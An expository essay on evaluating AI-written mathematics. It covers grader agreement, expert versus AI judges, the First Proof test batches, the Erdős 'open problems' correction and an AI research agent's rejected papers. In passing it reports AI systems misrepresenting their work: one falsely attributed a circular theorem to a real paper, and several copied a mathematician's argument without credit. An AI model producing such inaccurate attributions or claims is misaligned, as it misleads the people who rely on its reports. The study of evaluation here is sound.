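What graders miss is easier to examine in mathematics, because a faulty step in a proof is written down. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected proofs that five AI models wrote for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. They recruited 48 experts, whose training ranged from doctoral coursework to a PhD, and had each grade only in areas where they had published. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs.

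The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The most lenient AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' total, with 72.2%, partly because its two kinds of error largely cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. Its overall pass rate alone would therefore make it seem a much better grader than it was.

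The size and direction of the gap between the models' scores and the experts' depended on the subfield. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted unstated steps that any specialist would know how to fill in, while the models deducted points for them. If so, expertise makes a grader more lenient about some omissions and stricter about others, and adjusting scores by a fixed amount could not correct for its absence.

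In one algebra problem, a model had to prove a property of certain mappings of a number system onto itself. Its proof claimed that such a mapping leaves every rational number unchanged, but the argument for that claim was circular. The human expert noticed this and gave the proof half marks. All seven AI judges missed it, and several gave full marks. Another mathematician might have been more forgiving, because the claim is true and has a short standard proof, but a grader has to notice the circular argument before deciding how much it matters.

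Two judges can also give similar scores for different reasons. The expert gave a graph theory proof 0.5 because it never used an assumption that the result requires. GPT-5.2 Pro missed this main objection and gave 0.75, taking marks off because the proof was incomplete.

Gonzalez and colleagues compared experts with AI models, not with mathematicians from other fields, so their results can't show how much of the gap is due to subject knowledge. Measuring that would require giving the same proofs to equally careful mathematicians, some who specialize in the proofs' subject and some who don't.

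### Kappa, and the value of an answer key

Percentages of agreement can flatter graders. If two graders each pass 90% of outputs at random, they will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders improve on chance. If these two agreed on 85% of the outputs, their kappa would be

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It can also be negative.

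Where there are more than two possible grades, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here *i* and *j* are the positions on the scale of the two graders' grades, and *N* is the number of possible grades. *O* is how often each pair of grades occurred, and *E* is how often it would have occurred if each grader had given the same mix of grades independently of the other.

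Ospanov, Feng and colleagues used this measure in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). They created 48 flawed solutions by deliberately inserting errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two human experts graded these from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76. AI graders that had a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70, a level that some researchers in educational testing treat as acceptable. Without those aids, none exceeded 0.53.

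An answer key helped but did not close the gap. A few small models did worse with the key because they couldn't follow the reference solution. The study is small, and errors that people insert may be easier or harder to spot than those AI systems make on their own. Most of the models in the two 2026 studies are no longer the newest, and newer ones may well grade better.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail what a key contributes. Five people with experience of the Putnam or a national olympiad graded 435 AI solutions to competition problems from 0 to 7. AI models then graded a sample of the solutions with different aids. The table gives the average distance between the models' marks and the experts' marks.

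| AI grader | No aids | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

DeepSeek-R1 graded more accurately with a marking scheme than the two stronger models did without one. The scheme helped all three more than a worked solution did, probably because it specified how many marks to deduct for each missing step. Part of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the human experts had used the same schemes, and a grader who follows the same document will agree with them more often, even where the document is wrong. Another AI model had written the schemes from official solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

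### How two physicists graded the same work

Most of these comparisons used the expert's grade as the correct answer. To test how far that grade could be trusted, Gomez and colleagues asked a second physicist to repeat part of the grading. The first physicist had supervised the project and helped write the laboratory's notes, while the second had not run any of the sessions or seen their notebooks. Both co-authored the study, and neither knew which AI session a claim came from.

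The second physicist graded 56 claims from the agent's reports, which broke down into 212 items. A physicist could grade each item correct, partly correct or wrong, or rule it unverifiable. On the 145 items that both physicists graded, they gave the same grade 64.8% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.383. The team had sealed a prediction of at least 70% agreement beforehand. Agreement was highest, at 78%, on the agent's decisions about what to measure, and lower on its readings of the data (57%) and its final verdicts (60%).

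The two physicists agreed exactly more often than the olympiad graders did, yet their kappa was only about half as high. A one-mark disagreement has a weight of 1/49 on an eight-mark scale, while a one-grade disagreement has a weight of 1/4 on HERA's three-grade scale. Ospanov and colleagues had also aimed their planted errors at randomly chosen marks, so their graders would have agreed less often by chance. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the two pairs of experts by kappa.

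Of the 51 disagreements, 42 were one step apart on the grading scale and nine were contradictions, in which one physicist marked an item correct and the other marked it wrong. The physicists differed mostly in strictness. The first took marks off for poor data before he considered the reasoning, while the second judged the reasoning and noted the caveat that the agent should have added. On one claim, both found the measurements too coarse for the agent's analysis, but the first marked the claim wrong and the second marked it partly correct. More knowledge of graphene would not have settled this, because they disagreed about what the grade was for.

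They disagreed even more about which items could be verified. The second physicist ruled 51 items unverifiable and the first ruled 24, but only eight items were on both lists. If they had picked those numbers of items at random, about six would have overlapped. The kappa for whether an item was verifiable is only 0.07. The first physicist had marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct. He may have been able to verify more because he had measured the devices himself, or he may have filled gaps in the agent's evidence from memory. Gomez and colleagues published the counts but did not analyse the reasons for the disagreement. If "unverifiable" counts as a grade, the two agreed on 102 of the 212 items, or 48%.

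In the study's main comparison, every session with the laboratory's full notes scored higher than both sessions without them, under both physicists' grades. But the first physicist gave one of the sessions without notes 0.53, far below the weakest session with them, while the second gave it 0.80, only 0.002 below the weakest. A reader who had only the first physicist's grades would think the notes made much more difference than a reader who had only the second's.

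### Specialists can be harsher or kinder

Strictness varies from person to person. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that it also changes with closeness to the subject. They ran part of a grant competition at an American medical school as an experiment. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals, and applicants did not know who was scoring them.

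Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Scores from the closest and most distant pairings differed by 1.1 points on a 10-point scale, which is large given that scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between proposals and between evaluators. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

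Boudreau and colleagues favor the explanation that experts see more of both the merits and the flaws in a proposal, and that flaws are harder for outsiders to see. Anybody can understand that a cure for diabetes would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to notice that the proposed experiment can't work. The researchers also looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests, but the pattern didn't fit. It didn't look like random error either, which would have made distant evaluators less consistent but not more generous. If the researchers are right, averaging many non-specialists' scores won't remove the upward bias, because they all miss the same flaws.

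The study can't show that the harsher scores were more accurate, since nobody knew the proposals' true quality. Evaluators also marked down highly novel proposals, which may have been a mistake. But the finding is a reason to be wary of comparing scores across subjects. If close specialists grade a model's biology and generalists grade its chemistry, the model may look worse at biology when it is equally good at both.

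Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. The bias seems to have favored applicants close to the reviewer. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's research, according to the American Economic Association. Such bias helps strong and weak applications alike, while expertise ties the decision more closely to quality, which Li measured by later citations. In an early version of the study, each additional close reviewer among a committee's permanent members raised an application's chance of funding by 3%, as Love reports in *When the Experts Are Biased*.

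Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate the costs of bias", so replacing reviewers close to the research with impartial ones could make funding decisions worse. The margin was small, and citations measure quality imperfectly, partly because researchers in a popular field cite one another more.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and might gain if money went to their field. Reviewers in the medical school's competition did not know the author, and they were harsher on work close to their own. Hiding identities may therefore remove some of the favouritism while preserving the specialist's greater ability to find faults. In AI evaluation, that would mean hiding which system produced an answer. It would not help with a mathematician who hopes her own problem is too hard for any AI system, because she would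 recognise the problem.

### Where a match matters most

An evaluator's subject knowledge matters most when nobody has written down what a correct output looks like, and when a wrong output would look right to a non-expert.

| Task | Suitable grader | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one short answer | A computer, or a generalist with the answer | The grader only compares two answers |
| Program with automatic tests | A computer | The expertise went into the tests |
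| Olympiad proof with a marking scheme | A mathematician from any field | The scheme lists the steps and their value |
| Graduate-level proof without a key | A specialist in the subfield | Outsiders can't tell a standard omission from a gap |
| Proof of a new result | Somebody who works on closely related problems | No reference solution may exist |
| Laboratory protocol | Somebody who has done the procedure, with an elicitation expert | A fluent protocol can still fail |
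| Borderline reading of data | At least two people who match the exact task | Even close specialists often differ |

The upper half of the table still depends on specialists, but they do their work before the grading starts. They write the key and decide what each step is worth, and many generalists can then grade with one good key. This is a sensible use of scarce experts when thousands of outputs answer the same few questions. A key does not help with a result that nobody has proved before, so Ospanov and colleagues exclude the review of new theorems from their method. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, uses expert referees.

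A key can also lead a generalist to mark down a correct answer that takes an unexpected route. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the marking scheme as a guide, not a checklist, and to give credit for valid alternatives. A generalist will find that hard because it means judging an argument the key does not cover. The appointing party can handle this at low cost by having generalists grade the answers that follow the key and pass the rest to a specialist. It should also send the specialist a random sample of the proofs that seemed to follow the key, since a generalist may miss an error in them.

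## First Proof: a mathematics test before and after it appointed its own referees

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove mathematical statements that researchers have already proved but not yet published. The research mathematicians who organise it ran three rounds in 2026, which they call batches. In February they released the problems but graded nothing, so AI companies had to find their own experts. In June and October they ran the systems themselves and appointed about 30 referees each time.

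### Ten problems and no graders

The ten questions in the first batch came from the organisers' own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The organisers posted encrypted answers and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Beforehand, they had given GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think one attempt at each of many of the questions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

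Abouzaid and colleagues did not want anyone to treat their ten questions as a benchmark, because there were too few of them and there was no formal grading scheme. A question could have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert would have to assess each answer. The group was best placed to do this but had not agreed to. It was free of the obvious conflicts of interest, since it took no funding for the project and none of its members worked for or advised an AI company.

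### The companies find their own experts

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six solutions (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February the company no longer counted problem 2 among them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the change to the organisers' official commentary and to further analysis by other mathematicians. The Sociable reports that the count rose from five to six, but OpenAI's account shows that six was the earlier figure.

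OpenAI did not name its experts or say how many had read each proof. James Lee, one of its researchers, said the team was particularly pleased when the model solved problems 6 and 4, because they came from "fields familiar to many of us". Staff could presumably check those two proofs. Problem 2 concerns representations of matrix groups, a subject close to number theory, and the correction to its proof came from outside OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't explain why its experts had thought that proof was likely to be correct. They may not have specialized in the right field, or they may have rushed, since Pachocki called the whole effort a side-sprint done in a week.

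Even a correct proof would not have shown what the model could do alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had seemed promising. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". A mathematician who picks the best attempt does part of the work credited to the model. OpenAI conceded that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

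It is less clear whether OpenAI also broke the rules. Scientific American reported that First Proof disallowed human mathematical input, and the newsletter that published Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* said OpenAI's input was strictly against the rules. But the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how people should engage with the problems.

Google DeepMind also made claims about the first batch for a system called Aletheia, based on the majority opinion of the experts it consulted. A majority is a weak standard for a proof. One real gap invalidates a proof, however many readers miss it, so the dissenting expert may be the one who read most carefully. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind had chosen the people who assessed its claims.

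The organisers had hoped to learn from the public's attempts, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. It was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done. For the second batch, the organisers set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and decided to do the testing and grading themselves.

### The organisers run the systems

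Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the new procedure in *First Proof Second Batch*. Only models publicly available by 28 May were eligible. They could work alone or inside a harness, software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. The organisers ran every system on their own cloud account and gave each one ten problems, 24 hours and no human help. Each system's makers had to let First Proof publish its code, outputs and logs.

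These conditions removed the doubts about human input but also kept out the most advanced models. The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal systems, so the June results could not confirm or refute OpenAI's February claims about its internal model. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that OpenAI was the only company that agreed to take part. It entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three entrants were harnesses from academic teams.

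The organisers took most care over the problems. Contributors had to supply a proof of at most eight pages and promise not to work for or advise AI companies between March and September. Before the test, contributors recorded how novel and difficult they thought their solutions were, which made it harder to call a problem easy once an AI system had solved it. One expert suggested by the contributor checked each human solution, and at least two readers assessed each AI answer.

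### How First Proof found and instructed its referees

The organisers asked each problem's authors to list mathematicians qualified to grade it. After several rounds of invitations, they had three referees per problem, 30 in all. This is a good way to find referees in the right field, since few people know better than the author who works on the question, but it gives some influence to somebody with a stake. Reviewers tend to be kinder when authors suggest them for their own papers. Here, though, the authors were suggesting judges of a machine's answers, so an author who wanted the problem to look hard might be tempted to name strict referees. There is no sign in the reports that anybody did.

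Each system's solutions carried random animal names, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors could see which system was which. The editors assigned two or three referees to each submission, depending on how intricate it looked, and relied partly on quick opinions from the problem's authors. The referees then met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They were to give correctness the most weight, comment on novelty, exposition and citations, and choose one of four grades.

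| Grade | Meaning | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | No |
| Reject | The strategy can't clearly be saved | No |

The pass mark therefore lay between minor and major revisions, and some referees asked where exactly that boundary was. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing any error or gap in the proof. If the referee would be confident enough in the repair not to check it, the revisions were minor. Otherwise they were major. This test is practical because it measures a gap by the trouble it would cause a working mathematician. But referees also have to predict somebody else's competence, and a referee who could fill the gap in five minutes may overestimate how easily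 others could.

Finally, the editors read the reports and gave each submission a single verdict. They knew which system had written it, so the blinding did not cover this step. It would have been easy to hide the systems' names until the verdicts were final. But the organisers published the referees' reports along with their own reasoning, so readers who suspect favouritism can check where the editors disagreed with the referees.

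The referees were not fully independent of each other either. They could ask each other questions only for clarification and had to reach their own judgements. But they debated whether to reject one submission to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, and spent a long time working out how someone might fill its main gap. The discussion probably helped them understand the proof better, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had never spoken.

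### Seventeen passes in June

Adding up the editors' verdicts gives these totals.

| System | Main model | Passes | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

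Of the 39 submissions, five were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 failed outright. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. On that problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and falsely attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author.

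Scientific American put the best system's score at "six or seven" and attributed the range to answers close to an unclear pass mark. The published verdicts give ProofCouncil six. The editors' summaries don't mention any submission that some referees passed and others failed, which makes the magazine's explanation less convincing. Problem 6 may explain the range better, because repeated errors on OpenAI's servers kept ProofCouncil from producing an answer. The organisers noted that it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem, and thought it would plausibly have matched that model's flawless proof on this one. That's a fair guess about the system's ability, but the referees had no proof to grade.

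Momus's makers reported signs that a timeout or a similar fault had corrupted at least four calls to the model, so its single run may understate what it could do. The organisers ran every system only once, which stopped entrants from picking their best attempt but also meant that bad luck could lower a score.

An answer could pass without being publishable, and sometimes without completely solving the problem. The referees agreed that UCLA's proof for problem 7 was correct but would not meet publication standards. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds, which is still not fully known. The human authors had proved it for all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil ruled out most values above one third and proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. All three referees asked only for minor revisions and thought the 2/*k* family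 was new. Their verdict seems generous if "solved" means settling the question, but about right if it means matching what the humans had done.

Some of the UCLA team later tested a newer harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that it passed all ten, including problem 4, under their own criterion. An AI verifier accepted nine of the proofs as complete, and the tenth pass was a partial answer to problem 3. In June the referees had passed five of the ten answers from the team's earlier harness. The difference isn't all due to lenient grading, since Ansatz may well be better and some of its passes came from continued searches. But Jiang and colleagues say that these outcomes differ from expert validation, and until specialists read the new proofs, an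 outsider can conclude mainly that the system satisfied its own checker.

### The word "everywhere" in problem 5

Problem 5 best showed why the organisers needed specialists. It concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod under random noise, with an extra push that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The task was to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one invariant measure, a statistical state that the system never leaves once in it.

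ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof. It correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which is fairly easy. To show that there is only one, it needed a property called absolute continuity to hold from every starting point, and it cited a published result for this. That result guarantees the property only for *almost* every starting point, so there may be a set of exceptions to which the known measure gives zero probability. A second invariant measure could be concentrated on that set, so the argument does not show that there is only one.

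The submission itself called the property the key point. It cited a real theorem but misstated it as holding "everywhere" instead of "almost everywhere". Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. A careful mathematician from another field could have found it by comparing the submission's statement with the source, but would first have had to suspect that particular citation. All three referees recommended rejection.

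Specialists were just as useful for recognising success. ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem took a different route from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Its writing needed work, and a generalist comparing it with the human solution would have found that the steps did not match. The three referees called it novel and essentially flawless.

### The referee whose paper was missing

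In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. For First Proof he set a related problem about maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, phrased so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his published argument into the new setting.

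None of the three systems gave Schwartz proper credit. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro mentioned his paper only as background to the other half of the proof. One referee wrote of the UCLA submission that, since it cited the older papers, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The organisers don't name the referee, but they note that the review makes the referee identifiable, and the missing paper was Schwartz's.

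It seems that Schwartz wrote both the problem and the uncredited source, and then judged the answers. He had an obvious reason to be annoyed with the submissions, but he was also probably better qualified than anyone else to say whether they were correct. A referee who didn't know his paper might have credited the systems with his ideas.

A First Proof rule dealt with most of this conflict. A comprehensible and mathematically correct solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. An angry referee could therefore lower a correct proof by only one grade, from essentially flawless to minor revisions, which was still a pass. The editors gave all three submissions minor revisions, though the organisers say that copying like ProofCouncil's would probably have got a human author rejected at once.

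The rule would not stop resentment from influencing the judgement of correctness, for instance by making an unclear step look like a gap. One of the referees did find a step of the UCLA proof unclear, and on further analysis it turned out to follow from a textbook formula. The second referee and the published reports also offered some protection.

The rule is sensible for a capability evaluation, because bad citations don't make a proof false, but it means that a pass doesn't show where the ideas came from. Nature reported that First Proof was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Problem 2 was new, but its solution had a published model. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years.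 The three systems did what he expected of such a student.

### Donations from the companies under test

The first batch cost little and needed no donors. The second required money for thirty referees, travel and cloud computing, so First Proof asked for unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems it was considering testing. OpenAI and Anthropic donated, although Anthropic did not enter a system in June. Philanthropic foundations also donated, partly so that the organisers could test academic systems.

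"Unrestricted" means that the donors attached no conditions, but First Proof set its own limits. It spends the companies' money on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and pays none of it to the editors or the foundation's directors. This division is clever because the editors knew which proofs came from OpenAI's model, while the referees, who benefited from OpenAI's money, did not.

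It does not remove the foundation's interest in future donations, and the editors run the foundation. The donors' money also cannot be entirely separate from other spending, since a dollar that pays a referee frees a dollar for something else. Still, the limits compare well with FrontierMath, where the contributors did not know that OpenAI was the funder. First Proof named its donors in the report on the results, and OpenAI neither owned the problems nor saw them before the test.

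By October the supporters also included Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and DARPA (the US military's research agency). First Proof (2026) says it used the donations from OpenAI and Anthropic only for scientific and outreach activities. This description is looser than June's because it would also cover publicity for the results.

### October: separate scores, some of them negative

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again without human input. On 8 and 9 October, 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the entrants: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Siege, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5; a new version of ProofCouncil built mainly around Astra; MerLean, another academic harness; and Humanize, which used Kimi K3, an open-weight model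 that anyone can download and run.

Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June, the single grade "minor revisions" had covered both small mathematical errors and poor citations, although the organisers' results table showed which of the two was the reason for the grade. Under the new scoring, a proof like those for Schwartz's problem could get full marks for correctness and a very low mark for attribution.

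Scores could also be negative, and First Proof's chart of the averages runs from above 0.6 down to −0.6 or below. The organisers introduced negative scores so that systems would give no answer in preference to a wrong one. Suppose, for simplicity, that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system that thinks its proof is correct with probability *p* can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

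which is above zero only if *p* is more than one half. A system that wants the highest total should hold back any proof that is more likely wrong than right. But the headline results count problems solved, and in that count a blank and a wrong answer are equally worthless. A developer that cares about headlines should still submit everything. Siege left some problems unanswered. If readers look only at the number of passes, they will give it no credit for the restraint that the scoring was meant to encourage.

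ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly for $1,888, and Astra on its own answered seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system, ignoring flaws in citation and exposition. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run and solved none, with major errors in every submission. The systems' writing was weaker than their mathematics. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses got a negative average score for exposition.

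### Why nine is not simply three better than six

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems in October than in June. This matches the June verdicts for OpenAI's model, which give it five, but it implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, when the editors had passed only six of its proofs. The release may have counted problem 6 in that score, although ProofCouncil never produced an answer to it, but the release doesn't confirm this.

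The larger difficulty is that almost everything else changed between the batches.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| OpenAI's model | Unreleased model | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Some | None | None |
| Who chose the graders | OpenAI | First Proof | First Proof |
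| Form of the verdict | "High chance of being correct" | Four grades | Three separate scores, which could be negative |

OpenAI claimed five correct proofs in February, and First Proof's editors passed five in June. The February model had human help and several attempts at some problems, and nobody knows how the June referees would have graded its proofs. The equal counts therefore don't show that OpenAI had made no progress, or that its own experts were as strict as First Proof's.

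The problems may also have become easier or harder. Longer human proofs suggest harder problems, but page length is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends heavily on whether a similar proof is already in print, as with Schwartz's problem. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several models, none of which solved any of the ten. The test scores therefore depend partly on which models the contributors used for screening. They could not use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which wasn't available on terms that kept the problems private, and it later solved half of them.

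Ten problems is also a very small sample. If chance alone had spread ProofCouncil's 15 passes over the 20 problems in the two batches, nine or more would have fallen in the October batch about 15% of the time. For the OpenAI model's 12 passes, the chance of seven or more in October is about 32%. These scores alone would be weak evidence that the newer models are better at mathematics, though there is plenty of other evidence that they are.

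Comparisons within a batch are safer, because the systems face the same problems and referees under the same rules. In October ProofCouncil beat Astra by two problems, so the harness and its additional models probably helped. The gap between nine and zero is far too large to be due to chance. But First Proof also infers that open-weight systems as a group are further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. It tested only one such model in one harness, and according to its glossary, a model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Running Kimi K3 inside ProofCouncil would help separate the model's weakness from the harness's.

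The batches would also be easier to compare if the organisers reran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on each new set of problems, with its name hidden from the referees. Changes in its score would show how far the problems and the grading had shifted. This would cost about $117 at June's prices and take more of the referees' time. The fourth batch, in January 2027, will instead test open-weight and closed systems separately. If the two groups get different problems, readers can no longer compare them directly, even within a batch.

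## Reassessments that changed or qualified a first verdict

OpenAI stopped counting problem 2 among its likely First Proof successes after mathematicians read the same proof more closely. Besides regrading an answer in this way, an evaluator can reassess a capability claim by running the same test again, trying harder to elicit the capability, or checking whether the test's questions are sound.

| Reassessment | What the evaluator does | What it can overturn | What it leaves open |
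|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Gives the same outputs to new graders, or applies a new scoring rule | A marking error in either direction | Whether the system would do as well on another attempt |
| Rerunning | Gives the system the same tasks under the same conditions | A result that depended on luck, a technical fault or undisclosed settings | Faults in the questions, which affect every run |
| Stronger elicitation | Adds better tools, prompts, time or computing power | A verdict that the system can't do something | Whether ordinary users would get the same performance |
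| Item check | Examines the questions, answer keys and automatic tests | The scores of every system that took the test | How the systems would do on sound questions |

One verified success under stronger elicitation refutes the verdict that a system can't do something, but another failure shows only that this attempt failed too. Reruns are harder to interpret. A system that solves a problem in 30% of attempts will fail a single run 70% of the time, but will succeed at least once in six independent runs 88% of the time. An evaluator who reruns a failed test until the system passes has learned that it can sometimes succeed, and should report how often.

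*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to recheck a mathematical result: rebuilding a computer-checked proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and independently reconstructing its argument. Rebuilding confirms that the steps follow from one another, but it doesn't show that the model could find the proof again.

### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

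Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a public list of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier described the ten more carefully, as "listed as open".

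Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Bloom's site lists a problem as open if he doesn't personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted their mistake.

Bloom's correction was an item check, so he didn't need to regrade any proofs. The ten problems could not show whether GPT-5 can prove new theorems, because their solutions were already in print. Few people could have been better suited to this check, because Bloom knew what the label "open" meant for all ten problems, while a specialist in one of the subjects might have known one of the papers. The reports mention no tie between him and OpenAI, but he had a small stake in the matter because his site's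 label had contributed to the confusion.

Some critics then overcorrected. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. But finding a paper that the keeper of the list has missed is useful, especially where the literature is scattered and authors use different terms. The evidence supported a claim about literature search, not the claim about proof that Weil had made.

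Bloom has since helped build a test that avoids this confusion, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. A system has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A month earlier, OpenAI had published ten results from an internal version of Astra, including several on Erdős problems. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI chose which successes to announce, while Adamczewski and Bloom gave every system the same problems, which Bloom had picked partly for their difficulty.

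### Two papers by an AI agent

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist cleared the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025, and the developer Intology reported that a larger conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubted that such acceptances show much. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted.

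Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a shift in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

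They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering and had started with hypotheses much like the researchers'. But it abandoned its best ideas after small experiments on hand-picked or synthetic data. In the paper on data shifts, it tried a few signals from inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

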